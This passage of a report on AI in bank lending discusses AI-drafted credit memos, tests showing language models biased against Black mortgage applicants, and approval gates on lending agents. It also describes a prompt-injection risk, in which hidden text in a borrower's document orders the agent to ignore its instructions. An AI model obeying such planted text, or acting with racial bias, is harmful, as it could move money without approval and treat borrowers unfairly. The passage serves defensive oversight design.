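| Borrower's identity | Company register | A different company with a similar name |

Linking each figure in the memo to a page of the accounts makes checking quicker. The links expose false figures but not missing facts, such as a cancelled contract that the memo omits. To find those, the officer needs the full list of documents, and she needs to ask the borrower her own questions before she reads the draft.

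The officer also has to write the judgement herself. Legal 500 warns that a memo can be accurate and complete yet give no sense of which facts matter most. Such a memo would be poor evidence that the person who made the decision understood the borrower. The officer could let the tool assemble the facts, then write the last paragraph, on why the bank should take this risk, without its help.

### Tests of language models on credit files

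Published tests cover only parts of this work. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang gave language models real US mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones. In the early results, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals.

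Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so a bank can't use the figures to judge a system it buys today. But it can repeat the method on its own supplier's model in a few hours.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that keeps the model's PD, the explanation of that PD, extracts from the lending policy and figures from the loan database as separate pieces of evidence, so that a reviewer can see where each came from. Tiwari tested the parts separately. The component that directs requests to the right tool was correct in 43 of 45 cases. The best search method put the right policy section first for about 93% of 28 questions, and all six database queries were correct.

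A component that fails on 10% of queries would still score six out of six about half the time. The prototype takes its borrower data from a ready-made table of LendingClub loans, so the results do not show how accurately a system reads a company's accounts. The tests also did not measure whether reviewers made better decisions.

An officer who can question an AI about its reasons may still rely on it too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could ask the AI about its reasons in a conversation, while others saw the same explanations on a dashboard. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and the over-reliance was worse when the conversation used a language model.

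### Why a vendor's update calls for new tests

When a supplier replaces the language model behind its tool, the bank's old test results are for a product it no longer uses. The screen may look the same, and the new version may be better on average, but the officer can still approve more bad files.

Suppose the old version of the tool got the profit wrong in 6 of 300 test files, usually by leaving it blank, and officers noticed 5 of those errors. The new version gets it wrong in only 3, but each time it gives a believable number, and officers notice none of them. The tool makes half as many errors as before, but the number officers miss has risen from 1 to 3.

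The bank should keep a set of old files whose key figures staff have checked by hand, and run every new version of the AI system on them before officers use it. It should count omitted facts as errors, as well as wrong figures. If a version makes no errors in 300 files, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The contract has to require notice of updates, or the bank may not know when to test. A major update is also a reason to remeasure how many errors officers catch.

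### What an agent should be unable to do alone

An agent can carry out a series of steps, such as requesting documents, running the PD model and preparing the contract. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and argue that controlling what data an agent can read is not enough. A bank also has to control what the agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them.

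For lending, an agent should need a person's approval before it:

- sends a binding offer or a refusal to an applicant
- pays out money, raises a limit or releases collateral
- changes an input or grade after the officer has seen it
- waives a policy rule or a condition of the loan
- alters its own permissions or any record of what it did

Written instructions to the agent are a weak way to enforce this, because a borrower's document might contain hidden text with orders to ignore them. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a poisoned document that leads to an action as an example of a failure that spreads. The payment system itself should block any payment that lacks approval from the officer's own account, which the agent cannot use.

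The approval should cover one borrower, one amount, one set of terms and one version of the file. If the officer approves €100,000 secured on the hotel's property and the agent then prepares a payment of €200,000, or removes the pledge, the approval no longer applies.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Banks can choose between several remedies, but researchers have tested few of them on lending and hardly any on loan officers.

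| Remedy | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement before the score | Best results in Green and Chen's 2019 loan experiment | Officers enter a quick guess to unlock the score |
| Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends it; no test on loan officers | Officers paste the same sentence, or a language model writes it |
| Audits of agreements | No direct test, but they reveal errors that override reports leave out | The auditor sees the first decision and copies it |
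| Caseload limits | Indirect: busy credit union officers used soft information less well | Officers have time but still no original documents |
| Planted test files | No published test in lending | Officers learn to recognise them |

Requiring officers to record a first judgement before they see the score has the best evidence behind it, and it also leaves a record the bank can check. Suppose an officer agrees with 98% of recommendations, but her first view matched the model in only 85% of cases. She changed her view to match the model in at least 13 of every 100 cases. The bank can review those cases to see whether there was good reason for the model's different recommendation or whether she abandoned something she knew. If her first view also matched in 98% of cases, either the cases are easy or she found out the score beforehand.

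The Colombian trial supports a similar procedure, since committees there reached more decisions when they had to make a provisional one before seeing the score. However, neither study measured error detection.

If the officer must give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, agreeing no longer takes less effort. *Unequal Uncertainty* says this is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but that nobody yet knows which kind of record improves decisions. The officer would find it harder to answer by habit if the bank asked her for one fact in favour of the recommendation and one against it, each with a page number from an original document, instead of giving her an empty text box. This might take five minutes a case, adding up to an hour of her day, so the bank has to lower her caseload to match.

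To audit sign-offs, a colleague who has not seen the model's output or the officer's decision could review from scratch a random sample of cases where the officer agreed with the model. If she finds a clear error in 3 of 100, the error rate among all such cases is probably between 1% and 8%. This finds real errors, but slowly, because most of the sampled decisions will be sound, so planted files produce more evidence for the same effort.

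### An officer who agrees with 98% of recommendations

Suppose an officer has handled 1,000 recommendations and agreed with 980. Very different officers could have produced that record:

| Wrong recommendations among the 1,000 | Errors she caught | Correct recommendations she overrode |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 19 |

She is perfect in the first row, but in the last she does no better than someone who overrides 2% of files at random. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show how well she reviews files. Setting a target for overrides wouldn't help, because she could meet it by picking files at random.

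To find out which officer it has, the bank prepares 50 files that each contain one serious error, such as the car park counted as profit, and mixes them into her normal work over several months. The original documents in each file must contain enough for her to find the error. She knows that some files are tests but not which ones. The bank also adds 50 test files without errors, since an officer who queried everything would catch every error. The payment system blocks payment on all 100 test files.

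She catches 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%, and queries 5 of the 50 files without errors. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for her true catch rate runs from about 28% to 54%. If 30 of her next 1,000 real recommendations are wrong and the errors are about as hard to find, she should catch about 12 and miss about 18. Across the interval, the expected number of misses ranges from about 14 to 22, and chance could push the actual number outside that range.

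The kinds of error she misses are more useful to know than the average:

| Planted error | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Figure that differs from the accounts | 12 of 15 | 55% to 93% |
| Breach of a policy rule | 6 of 15 | 20% to 64% |
| Important fact missing from the memo | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% |

The officer evidently checks numbers against the accounts, but she tends to miss facts that the memo leaves out. Telling her to be more careful wouldn't fix that. The bank could instead have her read the documents before the draft memo. Software that tests each rule would probably be cheaper and more reliable than an officer for catching policy breaches.

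The result depends on which errors the bank plants. If it plants only crude ones, she will look better than she is, and if it plants errors that nobody could find, the test is unfair. The best planted errors are based on real mistakes from past audits and defaults. The test also doesn't measure what she might learn by phoning a borrower, which may be her most valuable contribution.

Reviewing the 100 files takes about 67 hours of her time at 40 minutes each and costs €15,000 at €150 a review. It makes sense for most banks to spread the files across a team and judge the procedure instead of the person. Suppose the bank then makes officers read the documents first, hoping to raise the catch rate from 40% to 60%. It needs about 100 planted errors before the change and another 100 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.
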